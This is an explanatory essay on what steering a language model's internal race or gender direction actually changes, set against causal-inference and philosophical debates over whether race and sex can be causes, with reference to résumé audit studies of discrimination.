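# What it means to change a model's representation of race or gender

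## What is changed inside the model, and three things the change could mean

A large language model reads text and predicts what comes next by turning words into long lists of numbers and reworking those lists many times. Researchers can alter the lists while the model runs, and some have tried this with race and gender. They look for a pattern in the numbers that correlates with race or gender, strengthen or remove that pattern, and check whether the model's answer changes, for instance on whether a job applicant gets an interview.

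People usually summarize such an experiment by saying it changes the model's representation of race or gender. That phrase can mean several things, and what we can learn from the experiment about discrimination or stereotypes depends on which of them happened.

### Activations, layers and directions

A model first splits a text into words or pieces of words and gives each piece a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer is a round of calculation that revises every list based on the surrounding text, so the same word can have different lists in different sentences. Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, has 64 layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives "bank" and "spring" as examples of words that older methods represented with the same list in every sentence. The list that a model holds at one layer and one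 word position is called an activation, and it usually contains thousands of numbers.

If an activation had only two numbers, we could plot it as a point on graph paper. Suppose we give the model many sentences about men and the same sentences about women ("He fixed the printer", "She fixed the printer"), and plot the activation for each at the same layer. Say the "he" points cluster around (1, 2) and the "she" points around (5, 4). An arrow from the center of the first cluster to the center of the second goes 4 across and 2 up, and that arrow is a direction. If anything on the graph represents gender, it is this direction rather than either axis.

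Nobody can draw the picture with thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic stays the same. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many meaningful properties correspond to arrows of this kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, lists sentiment, truthfulness and the refusal of requests among the properties researchers can influence this way.

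### One résumé, one push

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job candidates by reading real résumés and answering Yes or No to an interview. Suppose the name and every pronoun are removed from one of these résumés, and the model answers No.

In the second run, a researcher adds some amount of the gender arrow to the activations at a chosen layer, which is called steering. On the graph paper, say the nameless résumé starts at 3 across and 3 up, midway between the two clouds. Half the arrow is 2 across and 1 up, so adding it moves the dot to 5 across and 4 up, where the "she" sentences were. The remaining layers then process the altered numbers as usual. If, for this job, they produce a Yes whenever the dot is higher than 3.5, the first run gives No and the second gives Yes on the same text.

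A push changes the answer only if the later layers use a quantity that changes along the arrow. If they had instead used the distance across minus twice the height, for example, the score would have been −3 both before and after the push.

The numbers here are invented, but Cyberey, Ji and Evans applied a similar procedure to simulated loan, university admission, court and medical decisions in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026). They removed the explicit markers of gender or race from the text or set them to "unknown". They then moved each activation to a neutral point on the arrow, pushed it in small steps towards one end or the other, and recorded the answer at every step. For the admissions task, the answer was Yes's share of the combined probability of Yes and No. If that share climbs steadily as the activation moves from masculine to feminine, the model's decision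 depends on whatever the arrow tracks. Karvonen and Marks wanted to remove such a dependence, so they held every candidate's activation at the midpoint between the two groups on their own arrow.

### Intervening and observing

Steering is an intervention in the sense philosophers and statisticians use. An intervention overrides whatever normally determines one variable and leaves every other mechanism alone. The change then affects whatever depends on that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains this with a gas grill. The knob and the gas supply determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. To intervene on the flame is to set it from outside, perhaps with kerosene and a match, regardless of the knob's setting. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, but the knob stays where it was.

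Observing differs from intervening, as a numerical example in the same entry shows. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. The deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines, but the bananas don't affect her migraines. An observer would find that she has a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days she eats a banana and on about 12 per cent of the others. If someone makes her eat a banana or forbids it, the chance of a migraine is 26 per cent either way. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing from intervening. Pr(migraine | banana) is the probability of a migraine given that one sees her eat a banana, and Pr(migraine | do(banana)), which uses the do-operator, is the probability given that one makes her eat it.

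A neural network is a convenient place to intervene because every step in it is a known calculation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a causal model in which the input determines the first layer, the first layer determines the second, and the second determines the output. Replacing an activation is then an intervention on that causal model. Adding a vector to an activation leaves the result dependent on the text, because it still depends on the activation's original value. Cyberey and colleagues first move the activation to a neutral point, which fixes its position along the vector's direction and is closer to what "do" means in causal inference.

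Researchers change a model's activations, rather than only checking whether gender can be read off them, because a model may carry information that it never uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word. If pushing the activations along a direction associated with gender changes the model's answer, then at least something along that direction affects the answer.

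What the steering vector changes remains open, because it was found by observing which activations went together with "she". Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, a software toolkit for steering, describe these vectors as directions that "correlate with targeted concepts". A correlate of gender is any feature that tends to occur with it, whether or not it is part of gender, such as certain hobbies, certain job titles or a gap in employment after a birth. Such a feature serves as a proxy when a reader or a model can use it to guess the attribute. A first name is the usual proxy in hiring experiments, but *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) notes that names also signal age, class and region. Karvonen and Marks used colleges as proxies for race. They took otherwise anonymous résumés and added membership in the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically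 Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. They matched the colleges roughly for standing and region, but acknowledge that a college may signal prestige, region or academic focus as well as race.

So the researcher has clearly set the position along the arrow, but labeling the experiment do(gender = female) does not settle whether that amounts to setting gender.

### Three things that may have changed

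Go back to the résumé whose answer went from No to Yes. A newspaper might report that changing the applicant's gender changed the decision.

The claim that the applicant's gender was changed is literally false, because changing the model's representation of gender doesn't change the person who sent in the résumé. The claim makes sense only if it means that the model would have answered differently had the applicant been of the other gender. But changing the representation is an odd substitute for changing the applicant, since it leaves the résumé as it was, and a woman with the same talents as a male applicant might well have had different jobs, clubs and gaps in her record.

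The push may instead have changed which gender the model attributes to the applicant. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) borrows the term "conceptual gender" for this attributed gender, which a model expresses, infers and uses to classify someone, whether from pronouns or from stereotypes. The attribution can be mistaken. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a pattern of activations counts as representing something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses the information, and the pattern could misrepresent the thing.

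An attribution also applies to a particular person. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave a model descriptions of eight characters in a row, each with a trait such as bravery or patience, and looked for where it tracked which character had which trait. The direction for "the current character is brave" was largely unrelated to the one for "the previous character is brave". They did not study race or gender, but if those work the same way, "the candidate is a woman" and "the manager mentioned just before is a woman" would be different directions. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes an intervention that directly changes which attribute is linked to which person. In a text where Alex sells beans and John sells pies, altering the part of the activation that records who came in which order makes the model name different goods for the same seller.

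The third possibility is that the change made the model's general idea of women more active, along with whatever the model associates with women, without making it treat anyone in particular as a woman. The best-known demonstration of this kind of change is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), which turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. Nobody had told the model that anything in the conversation was a bridge. But when asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to answer that it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge, so a concept that is active enough can also lead the model to apply it to something in particular, in this case itself.

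These three changes often occur together, so people use one phrase for all of them, but the résumé example shows that they can occur separately. If a man and a woman submit the same nameless page, word for word, the applicant's gender differs but the model's activations are identical, because the text is identical. If the page instead carries the name Daniel and the line "founded a mentoring scheme for women in engineering", the idea of women is presumably more active in the model than it would be without that line, yet any competent reader still takes Daniel for a man. The nameless page might also say that the candidate reported to a Mr Okafor. In their 2025 experiments, Cyberey and colleagues applied the push at every word position, a common choice. A push of that kind affects Mr Okafor as much as the candidate, because the arithmetic does not single out the applicant.

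We can't tell which of these changes occurred from the hiring answer alone. The model might say Yes because it now takes the candidate for a woman and favours women. It might also say Yes because activating the idea of women makes it give more weight to a sentence about diversity in the job advertisement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the general problem with a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by an unfamiliar route. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map or taken every right turn until she reached the school, and we can't tell which from her arrival. To distinguish the explanations, we would have to apply the same intervention while asking the model for other things, such as the candidate's pronoun, Okafor's pronoun and a short story about a lighthouse. If only the candidate's pronoun flips, the intervention has changed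 the gender the model attributes to the candidate. If the lighthouse story also fills with female characters, the intervention has had a broader effect.

### Too much and too little

In these experiments, researchers push a model along a direction labelled "race" or "gender". The central question is whether this changes one coherent attribute or several things that tend to occur with it. A direction can go wrong in two opposite ways.

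The arrow can include more than gender. Suppose the horizontal axis on the graph paper was gender and the vertical axis was how caring, as opposed to technical, a person seems. The arrow went 4 across and 2 up, and the rule for a Yes depended only on height. Then the candidate got the interview entirely for seeming more caring, and the change in gender had no effect. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026), which studies models that rank documents for a search query, warns that vectors made from gendered pairs "may not isolate gender alone" and may also disturb how the model matches search terms.

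An arrow can also carry too little information. One made only from "he" and "she" might capture little more than the grammar of pronouns. Pushing along it may then make the model write "she" about a candidate whom its later layers still represent as a man, because the text still mentions a fraternity.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) names the two qualities missing here. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. The paper's test case is grammar. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", an intervention tries to make the model represent "boy" as plural without changing its representation of "keys". Separately trained classifiers then check both representations. The overall score requires both completeness and selectivity, because an intervention that changes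 nothing is perfectly selective.

Everyone agrees which property is which in the example of boys and keys, but not in the case of gender. The sentences about the printer matched word for word, so the "she" cloud can only have been higher on the paper because the model had learned to associate women with caring. One can call the height contamination, because the researcher wanted gender and got a stereotype along with it. One can also say that the model's representation really does move up when it processes "she", so a push straight across would imitate something that never happens when the model processes text about a woman. Cyberey and colleagues deliberately take the second view. They build their gender vector from texts that include stereotyped traits as well as pronouns, because an audit should catch a model that discriminates through its associations. Someone who wants to know what the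 model does with gender alone would have to exclude those texts.

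## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

Social scientists and lawyers had to work out what it means to change someone's race or sex long before anyone steered a language model. To show that an employer discriminated, they need to show that the applicant's race made a difference. The usual method is to vary one thing and keep everything else the same, but nobody can vary an applicant's race this way. Some statisticians concluded that race and sex aren't causes at all. Others looked for something close to race that an experimenter can vary, such as the employer's impression of the applicant's race or the name on a job application.

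### Potential outcomes

Much of this debate uses a framework called potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits it to the statistician Donald Rubin and illustrates it with a fourth grader who spends a year in either a new arithmetic program or the standard one, then takes a test. The child would score Yt after the new program and Yc after the standard one. The effect of the new program on this child is Yt − Yc.

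The child attends only one program, so nobody ever sees both scores. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His statistical solution is to give up on the single child and ask about the average over many children, written E:

average causal effect = E(Yt − Yc) = E(Yt) − E(Yc)

Suppose four children would score 80, 60, 75 and 65 after the new program and 70, 65, 65 and 60 after the standard one. The individual effects are 10, −5, 10 and 5, which average 5. The two programs' averages are 70 and 65, which also differ by 5. The second calculation is useful because researchers can estimate each average from different children. If a coin toss decides which program each child gets and there are enough children, each group's average will be close to the average the whole population would have scored in that program.

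Estimating a cause's effect doesn't always require averaging over many cases. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can be fairly sure that it would otherwise have stayed off, because nothing else in the room changed. A language model allows a similar comparison. A researcher can run the same résumé through the same model with and without shifting its internal representation along the gender direction, and see both results. However, it remains uncertain what the shift changed inside the model.

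### Why Holland excluded race and sex

Holland's definition requires that each person could have received either treatment, as the fourth grader could have gone into the other program. Holland thinks race and sex don't meet this requirement because they are attributes, and a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. He and Rubin's motto for the general rule was "no causation without manipulation", which the legal scholar James Greiner repeats in *Causation and Manipulation*.

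Holland compares three explanations of why a student did well on an exam. If she did well because her teacher coached her, the alternative is clearly that the teacher doesn't coach her and she does worse. The alternative is less clear if she did well because she studied, since she chose to study, and an experimenter who stopped her would be imposing something on her. Holland thinks the third explanation, that she did well "because she is a woman", means only that women did better than men.

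The rule excludes much more than race and sex. Holland also objects to the claim that pupils' achievement affects which secondary school they choose, because he finds it hard to see how achievement could be a treatment. This is a serious drawback of the rule, since the claim is ordinary and probably true.

Pearl, the economist James Heckman and the philosopher Clark Glymour reject the restriction. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) summarizes their view that physical, practical or ethical obstacles to changing something have no bearing on whether it is a cause, and that one may simply imagine an intervention that sets race to another value. Holland would accept part of this, since he requires only that the experiment be possible in principle, even if nobody would ever carry it out. The disagreement is about whether "set race to another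 value" describes a definite change.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, agree with Pearl and draw a parallel with smoking. A smoker might have been a very different person without the habit, but comparing smokers with otherwise similar nonsmokers can still show the effects of smoking. Mossé and colleagues add that someone has to specify which similarities count.

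In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger asks whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could tell whether race caused a rejection or merely made it predictable. For Weinberger, it doesn't matter whether the changed person would be the same person.

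Even if a person's race could be changed, the change may be the wrong one to study. Weinberger discusses a thought experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. That child would lead a different life and would probably never apply for the same job, so the experiment couldn't explain why an employer turned down a particular applicant.

### The résumé experiment

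An audit study tests for discrimination by sending decision-makers matched applications that differ only in a cue to the applicant's race or sex. Earlier versions sent trained pairs of people to interviews, but the people in a pair never matched in every respect, and they knew the study's purpose. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés from fictitious applicants instead.

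Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job-search websites, altered them, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two from each pool. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, to one résumé and a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, to the other.

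They chose first names that were far more common in one group than in the other on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with it. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many respondents didn't recognize as Black.

Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the 2,435 résumés with white names and 6.45 per cent of the 2,435 with Black names. The researchers estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent. For Black names, the rate rose from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

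In Holland's terms, the résumé is the unit, the name is the treatment, and the gap of 3.2 percentage points estimates an average causal effect. That average covers employers who behaved differently. About 88 per cent treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody, while 8.4 per cent favored the white names and 3.5 per cent favored the Black names.

Holland could accept all of this, because an experimenter can change the name on a résumé. But most people care about the experiment as evidence about race, and Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. Drawing a conclusion about race from that effect requires a further argument, and there are three well-known attempts to make one.

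### Changing what the employer perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, keep the rule that a cause must be something one can manipulate, and choose a different treatment. Nobody can give an applicant another race, but an employer can perceive the same applicant as Black or as white. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the idea with a prosecutor who reads a case file and decides whether to file charges. If Y is 1 when the prosecutor files charges and 0 otherwise, and x stands for everything else in the file, the effect of perceived race is

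E[Y(perceived as Black, x) − Y(perceived as white, x)]

This choice also determines when the treatment happens. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner places it at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait. A degree earned before that moment can't be a result of the perception, so a researcher may compare applicants with the same degree. An interviewer's impression that the applicant was "difficult" comes afterwards and may be a result of the perception, in which case comparing only applicants who made the same impression would hide part of the discrimination. If the treatment were race from birth, nearly everything on a résumé would come after it and could be a result of it.

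The account needs a particular decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, accepts it for a jury in a capital case or a firm facing a discrimination suit. He does not accept it for "the public" or all employers in the United States, because in those cases treatment has no sensible starting point. He therefore thinks this method can't be used to study the effect of a candidate's race on an election.

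Weinberger's main objection is that we shouldn't need details such as how many people sat on a hiring committee, or when each of them noticed the name, to conclude that the committee discriminated. In an earlier version of his paper, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2021), he also asks what it would mean to manipulate a mental state, and points out that the experimenters changed a name but didn't directly change anyone's mental state. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object instead that perceiving someone's race may be inseparable from perceiving other things about them.

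An experimenter can change the race an employer perceives only through a cue, such as a name, so the result depends on how often the cue changes that perception. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, argues that researchers should measure the race employers perceive rather than rely on the race assigned to each applicant. Suppose a Black-sounding name makes half of employers think the applicant is Black, a white-sounding name makes none think so, and the name affects their decisions in no other way. A gap of 3.2 points across all employers would then mean a gap of 6.4 points among those whose perception depended on the name.

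The counterpart in a language model is a push that changes which race or gender the model attributes to the candidate. Here a researcher can change the internal state directly, which Weinberger says the résumé experimenters did not do. The researcher also knows at which layer the push happened, and whatever the later layers compute from the altered numbers comes after the treatment.

The two cases are alike except in what the researcher directly controls. An employer who reads "Lakisha Washington" at the top of a résumé forms an opinion about that applicant. A researcher who sets a model's activations exactly may still leave its assessment of the candidate unchanged. The pronoun questions suggested earlier would serve as a check like Rose's.

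### Changing one part of race at a time

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, describe race as a collection of elements, including skin color, dialect, neighborhood, religion and social standing, rather than a single thing that either changes or doesn't. Nobody can change all of these elements together, but an experimenter can change some of them. A study might expose people to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment did. It might also compare members of the same group who differ in one element, such as Black applicants from different neighborhoods.

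Weinberger objects that the bundle-of-sticks metaphor doesn't explain why the résumé experiment works. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from which an employer would infer the applicant's race, and tested whether people made that inference. They didn't choose names because names are part of race. The name is a proxy for race, and a proxy is distinct from what it represents. The metaphor also provides no rule for deciding which sticks belong in the bundle.

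Changing different elements of race can have different effects. In an example from Mossé and colleagues, changing "Harvard" to "Howard" on a résumé may affect an employer differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal", although both changes make it more likely that the applicant is Black. Total cholesterol poses a similar problem. It is the sum of one kind that raises the risk of heart disease and another that is associated with a lower risk, so raising the total has no definite effect unless the change in each kind is specified.

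The philosopher Alexander Tolbert takes this ambiguity as one of two reasons to be agnostic about whether race is a cause. The other is a lack of overlap. To separate the effect of race from the effect of wealth, a researcher needs to compare Black and white people at the same levels of wealth, and there may be almost none where segregation and discrimination have been severe enough. Tolbert concludes that researchers often lack the evidence to call race a cause and should withhold judgment, but doesn't deny that it is one.

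Mossé and colleagues treat the ambiguity as largely empirical. It makes sense to speak of the effect of race on an outcome if the different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect on that outcome, but it may not make sense otherwise. The overlap problem is less serious for an audit study, because the experimenter can write any résumé for anyone. But such a résumé may describe very few real people, and someone then has to argue that the comparison is still worth making.

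A push that activates a model's general idea of women and whatever it associates with them resembles changing several sticks at once. The arrow on the graph paper, for instance, always changed gender and how caring the person seemed in a fixed proportion. Tolbert's worry about mixtures applies here. Two researchers who build gender arrows from different texts may get different proportions, and so different effects on the same hiring decision, yet both would report their result as the effect of gender.

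The "sticks" that make up race in Sen and Wasow's account, however, are features of people's lives, such as where they live and how others treat them. The model's associations are learned from text, and some may not be part of anyone's account of race or gender. A researcher can also change gender in the model while leaving the caring score the same, whereas no experimenter can make an employer perceive a woman and switch off everything the employer associates with women.

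### Changing the signal

Weinberger's own proposal starts from the fact that the experimenters changed a name to learn about race. He describes the experiment with three variables: a category C (the applicant's race), a signal S (the name) and an outcome Y (the callback). Outside the experiment, an applicant of another race would probably have had a different name. The experimenter leaves C alone and changes S to the value it would have had if C had been different. If Y changes, race affects callbacks through the name.

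An ordinary intervention would cut the link between name and race, and an employer could infer nothing about race from a name chosen without regard to it. The experimenter does cut the link for this one résumé, because the name changes while the applicant stays the same. But the new name must be one that a real applicant of the other race might have, and employers must still read names as they usually do.

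Weinberger compares this to finding out whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see how far the bids fall. The fall would show that buyers care about authenticity, meaning whether the painting is an original, not what the catalogue entry says. Similarly, race can be a product of social practice and still be more than the names and other cues people use to recognize it.

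The proposal also covers experiments in which nobody changes a cue. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared drivers whom police stopped by day with those stopped after dark, when officers are less able to see a driver's race. A larger racial disparity in daylight is evidence that race affects whom the police stop. On the perception account, we would have to ask which officer perceived what and when, whereas for Weinberger it is enough that darkness obstructs the signal.

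The method works less well when the signals have no natural limit. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many people in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't settle whether voters held Clinton's gender against her, because people judge a smiling man differently from a smiling woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and then stood and spoken differently too. Weinberger concedes that once the list of changes becomes open-ended, the question of how Clinton would have fared as a man has no clear causal answer.

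Mossé and colleagues think the method's weak point is its distinction between signals of race and parts of race. The method requires every feature that an experimenter might vary, including schooling and social position, to be a signal of race rather than part of it. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, a view that many people who think race is socially constructed would reject. Weinberger would presumably reply that a name on a résumé is a simple enough case, and he seems to be right about that experiment.

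Swapping "he" for "she" in a résumé before a model reads it is a signal manipulation in Weinberger's sense. It provides evidence about whether the model would have answered differently if the applicant had been of the other gender. Steering usually aims to answer the same question, but it directly changes the activations that a signal would have affected. An experimenter can look up which names white applicants tend to have, but no comparable fact determines how far to move an activation in the steering direction. A researcher could base the distance on real texts about men and women, but a much larger change may produce activations that no résumé would cause.

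### What else a name tells an employer

None of this helps separate race from class, as Weinberger admits. Employers might have passed over Lakisha because they assumed she was poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated this problem. They signaled race with names rather than membership in minority organizations because they expected memberships to convey more than race, a problem Karvonen and Marks also had with alumni networks. Bertrand and Mullainathan also used birth certificates to check how educated the mothers who chose each name were, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and how often applicants with that name got callbacks.

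Later studies examined what people infer from names. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people are less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more commonly choose Jalen and Nia, while less educated Black mothers more commonly choose DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher who keeps only the names that everyone recognizes as Black will therefore tend to keep names from less educated families. A researcher who prefers names from educated families may find no discrimination only because employers didn't realize that the applicant was Black.

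*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* reports five surveys with about 11,500 responses. Americans tended to think that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes, and a lower social class. This happened even when the researchers told respondents how educated the person was.

These surveys are consistent with the earlier check on mothers' education, because class could affect an employer's judgment in two ways. The employer might know that Tanisha is a more working-class name than Nia. In that case, applicants with names that educated mothers tend to choose should have gotten more callbacks, and Bertrand and Mullainathan saw little sign of that. Or the employer might infer from either name that the applicant is Black, and assume from that alone that she is poor. Comparing one Black name with another can't detect this assumption,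 because the employer would make it about all of them.

An employer who reasons in the second way still treats the applicant worse because of her race, so the finding of discrimination still holds, but the 3.2 points may reflect beliefs about class as much as dislike of Black applicants. A steering vector made by contrasting texts about Lakisha with texts about Emily could also mix race with class, if the model has learned from its training text to associate the names with class as the survey respondents did.

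## Whether race can be varied while everything else stays fixed

An employer may read the name "Tanisha" and conclude that the applicant is Black and poor. These could be two beliefs or one. If they are two, a careful enough experiment could change the belief about race without changing the belief about class. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no experiment could vary race alone, because a history of unequal schooling, work and policing is part of what it means to be Black or white in the United States.

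Her objection differs from Holland's. She grants that researchers can get around the practical obstacles to changing someone's race, for instance by changing a name, but asks what they have changed by doing so.

### Modularity

In the 1970s, researchers looked for sex discrimination in graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university had admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, examine Pearl's causal diagram of this case. One arrow runs from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third directly from sex to admission. As equations:

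department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

Pearl takes the direct arrow to represent intentional discrimination. To measure it, we imagine making everyone apply to the math department, then compare how many get in when every form says "male" and when every form says "female".

This comparison works only if making everyone apply to math doesn't alter g, so that the admissions committee still responds to sex and department as it did before. Modularity is the general assumption that one can set one variable in a causal model without altering the mechanisms behind the others. The gas grill was modular, because lighting it with kerosene didn't change how a flame cooks meat.

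Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex differs from the flame. Drawing it as a separate variable implies that sex could still affect admissions, and would still mean the same thing, if men and women chose the same departments. But math is, in their phrase, "a male-y thing". More men than women apply to study it, and people associate it more readily with men. Facts like these help make sex the social category it is. In a society without them, a committee might infer something different from the word "female" on a form, and g might no longer be the same function.

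Mossé and colleagues, who reject the argument's conclusion, set it out for race in four steps:

1. An employer directly discriminates against someone because of her race only if her race causes the employer to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects aren't modular.
4. Therefore, causal models can't represent racial discrimination.

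One way to keep causal models is to replace race as the cause with something easier to separate from everything else, such as perceived race, one element of race, or a signal of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead give up the causal model and leave race as it is.

### Constitutive relations

The argument depends mostly on the step from "socially constructed" to "not modular". That step relies on a distinction between causing something and being part of what it is. Philosophers call the second relation constitutive.

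A cause and its effect exist separately, and the cause comes first, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. The hydrogen atoms in a water molecule don't cause it to be water in this way. To be a water molecule is to have two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom. If you remove one hydrogen atom, what remains is not water and has different properties.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the distinction to religion. "Why is John a Catholic?" has a causal answer, that his parents raised him as one, and a constitutive answer, that he attends Mass, believes in the resurrection and accepts the pope's authority. Suppose a researcher models attending Sunday Mass as an effect of being Catholic, then intervenes so that all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead. If the model is modular, "Catholic" still means what it did and still affects everything else in the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann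 find this absurd, because the intervention would have changed what Catholicism is.

One might object that experiments rarely change the social category itself. A single Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing Catholicism, and Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on a few thousand résumés without changing what those names mean in Chicago. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that individuals can depart from the pattern. Their example is Clara, a Catholic who rejects the pope and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. But they say we study people like Clara to learn about Catholicism in general, and that the pope remains a Catholic figure whatever she thinks of him. An admissions officer who reads that a Jewish applicant believes in papal infallibility still learns something related to Catholicism.

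That answer shows that changing one feature of a person doesn't isolate it from all the others, but the experiment can still have a definite result. If the officer rejects Clara and accepts someone otherwise like her who attends Mass, the difference in what was written about them affected the decision, even if it's hard to say what to call that difference.

### Discrimination as a thick concept

Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and gets a free newspaper from a shop. She grants that he would have had to pay without the makeup, but denies that this alone makes the shopkeeper's behavior discrimination.

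Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use an invented case to show how race differs from a purely physical trait. An admissions officer rejects applicants whose earlobes attach directly to the head because a boy with such earlobes once bullied her. The earlobes cause the rejections, and the officer is being unfair. But attached earlobes have no social meaning in our society, so the wrong is different from that of rejecting people for their race. The two wrongs would become similar if schools habitually steered children with attached earlobes away from math and people generally thought them less suited to it.

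Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes an act and evaluates it. "Chivalry" is an example, since people have to know a good deal about a society's customs to apply it. A thin concept such as "bad" evaluates an act without otherwise describing it. On this view, to call something racial discrimination, one has to know what a society's racial categories consist of and have a moral view about which ways of acting on them are wrong.

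She imagines an anthropologist on an island where some people, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks. Others step off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. The anthropologist could take away a Royal's cape and stick and find that people no longer step aside. But she would still have to find out what a Royal is to know whether people had been showing deference or just making room on a narrow path.

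Kohler-Hausmann argues that audit studies don't provide evidence of discrimination by isolating race. Her example is a researcher trying to give a Black and a white applicant the same education on paper. If both list a high school diploma, an employer who knows how segregated the city's schools are may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse one. If both list the same mostly white school, the employer may make other assumptions about how a Black student came to be there. Matching their test scores wouldn't avoid the problem, because scores partly reflect schooling. If the researcher could cancel every such assumption, all that would be left of race is skin color, and disliking it would be like disliking freckles. She thinks audit studies persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race.

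This argument convincingly explains why a causal effect isn't enough to establish discrimination, but it doesn't show that a causal effect is unnecessary. "Murder" is also a thick concept. A court relies on moral and social judgments when it convicts someone of murder, but the prosecution still has to show that the defendant caused the death.

### Perceiving race and perceiving the rest

Greiner and Rubin defined the treatment as the employer's perception of the applicant's race, rather than the race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that the same difficulty arises for perceived race, because perceptions of race and of other features relevant to a decision are often "co-constituted", meaning that each helps to make the other what it is.

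They support this partly with psychology. Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard reported that people are more likely to see a shove as violent if they think the person shoving is Black. Other cues can also affect which race people perceive. Jonathan Freeman and colleagues found that people were more likely to categorize someone as white if the person wore high-status clothing, and as Black if the clothing was low-status.

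Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches. Ursula, a visiting anthropologist, shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. Some see her with a pointed hat and warts, and others with a flat hat and no warts. The first group would see a witch casting a spell, and the second would see a woman talking to herself and waving a branch, although Ursula might say that both groups saw the same movements and only the woman's status differed.

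The point affects the earlier formula for perceived race, in which x, everything else in the prosecutor's file, had the same value on both sides. Suppose the file records no earlier arrests. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest will find this record surprisingly good for a Black arrestee and unremarkable for a white one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore replace x with bx, the record as belonging to someone perceived as Black, and wx, the record as belonging to someone perceived as white. With b and w for the perceived race itself, the effect becomes

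E[Y(b bx) − Y(w wx)]

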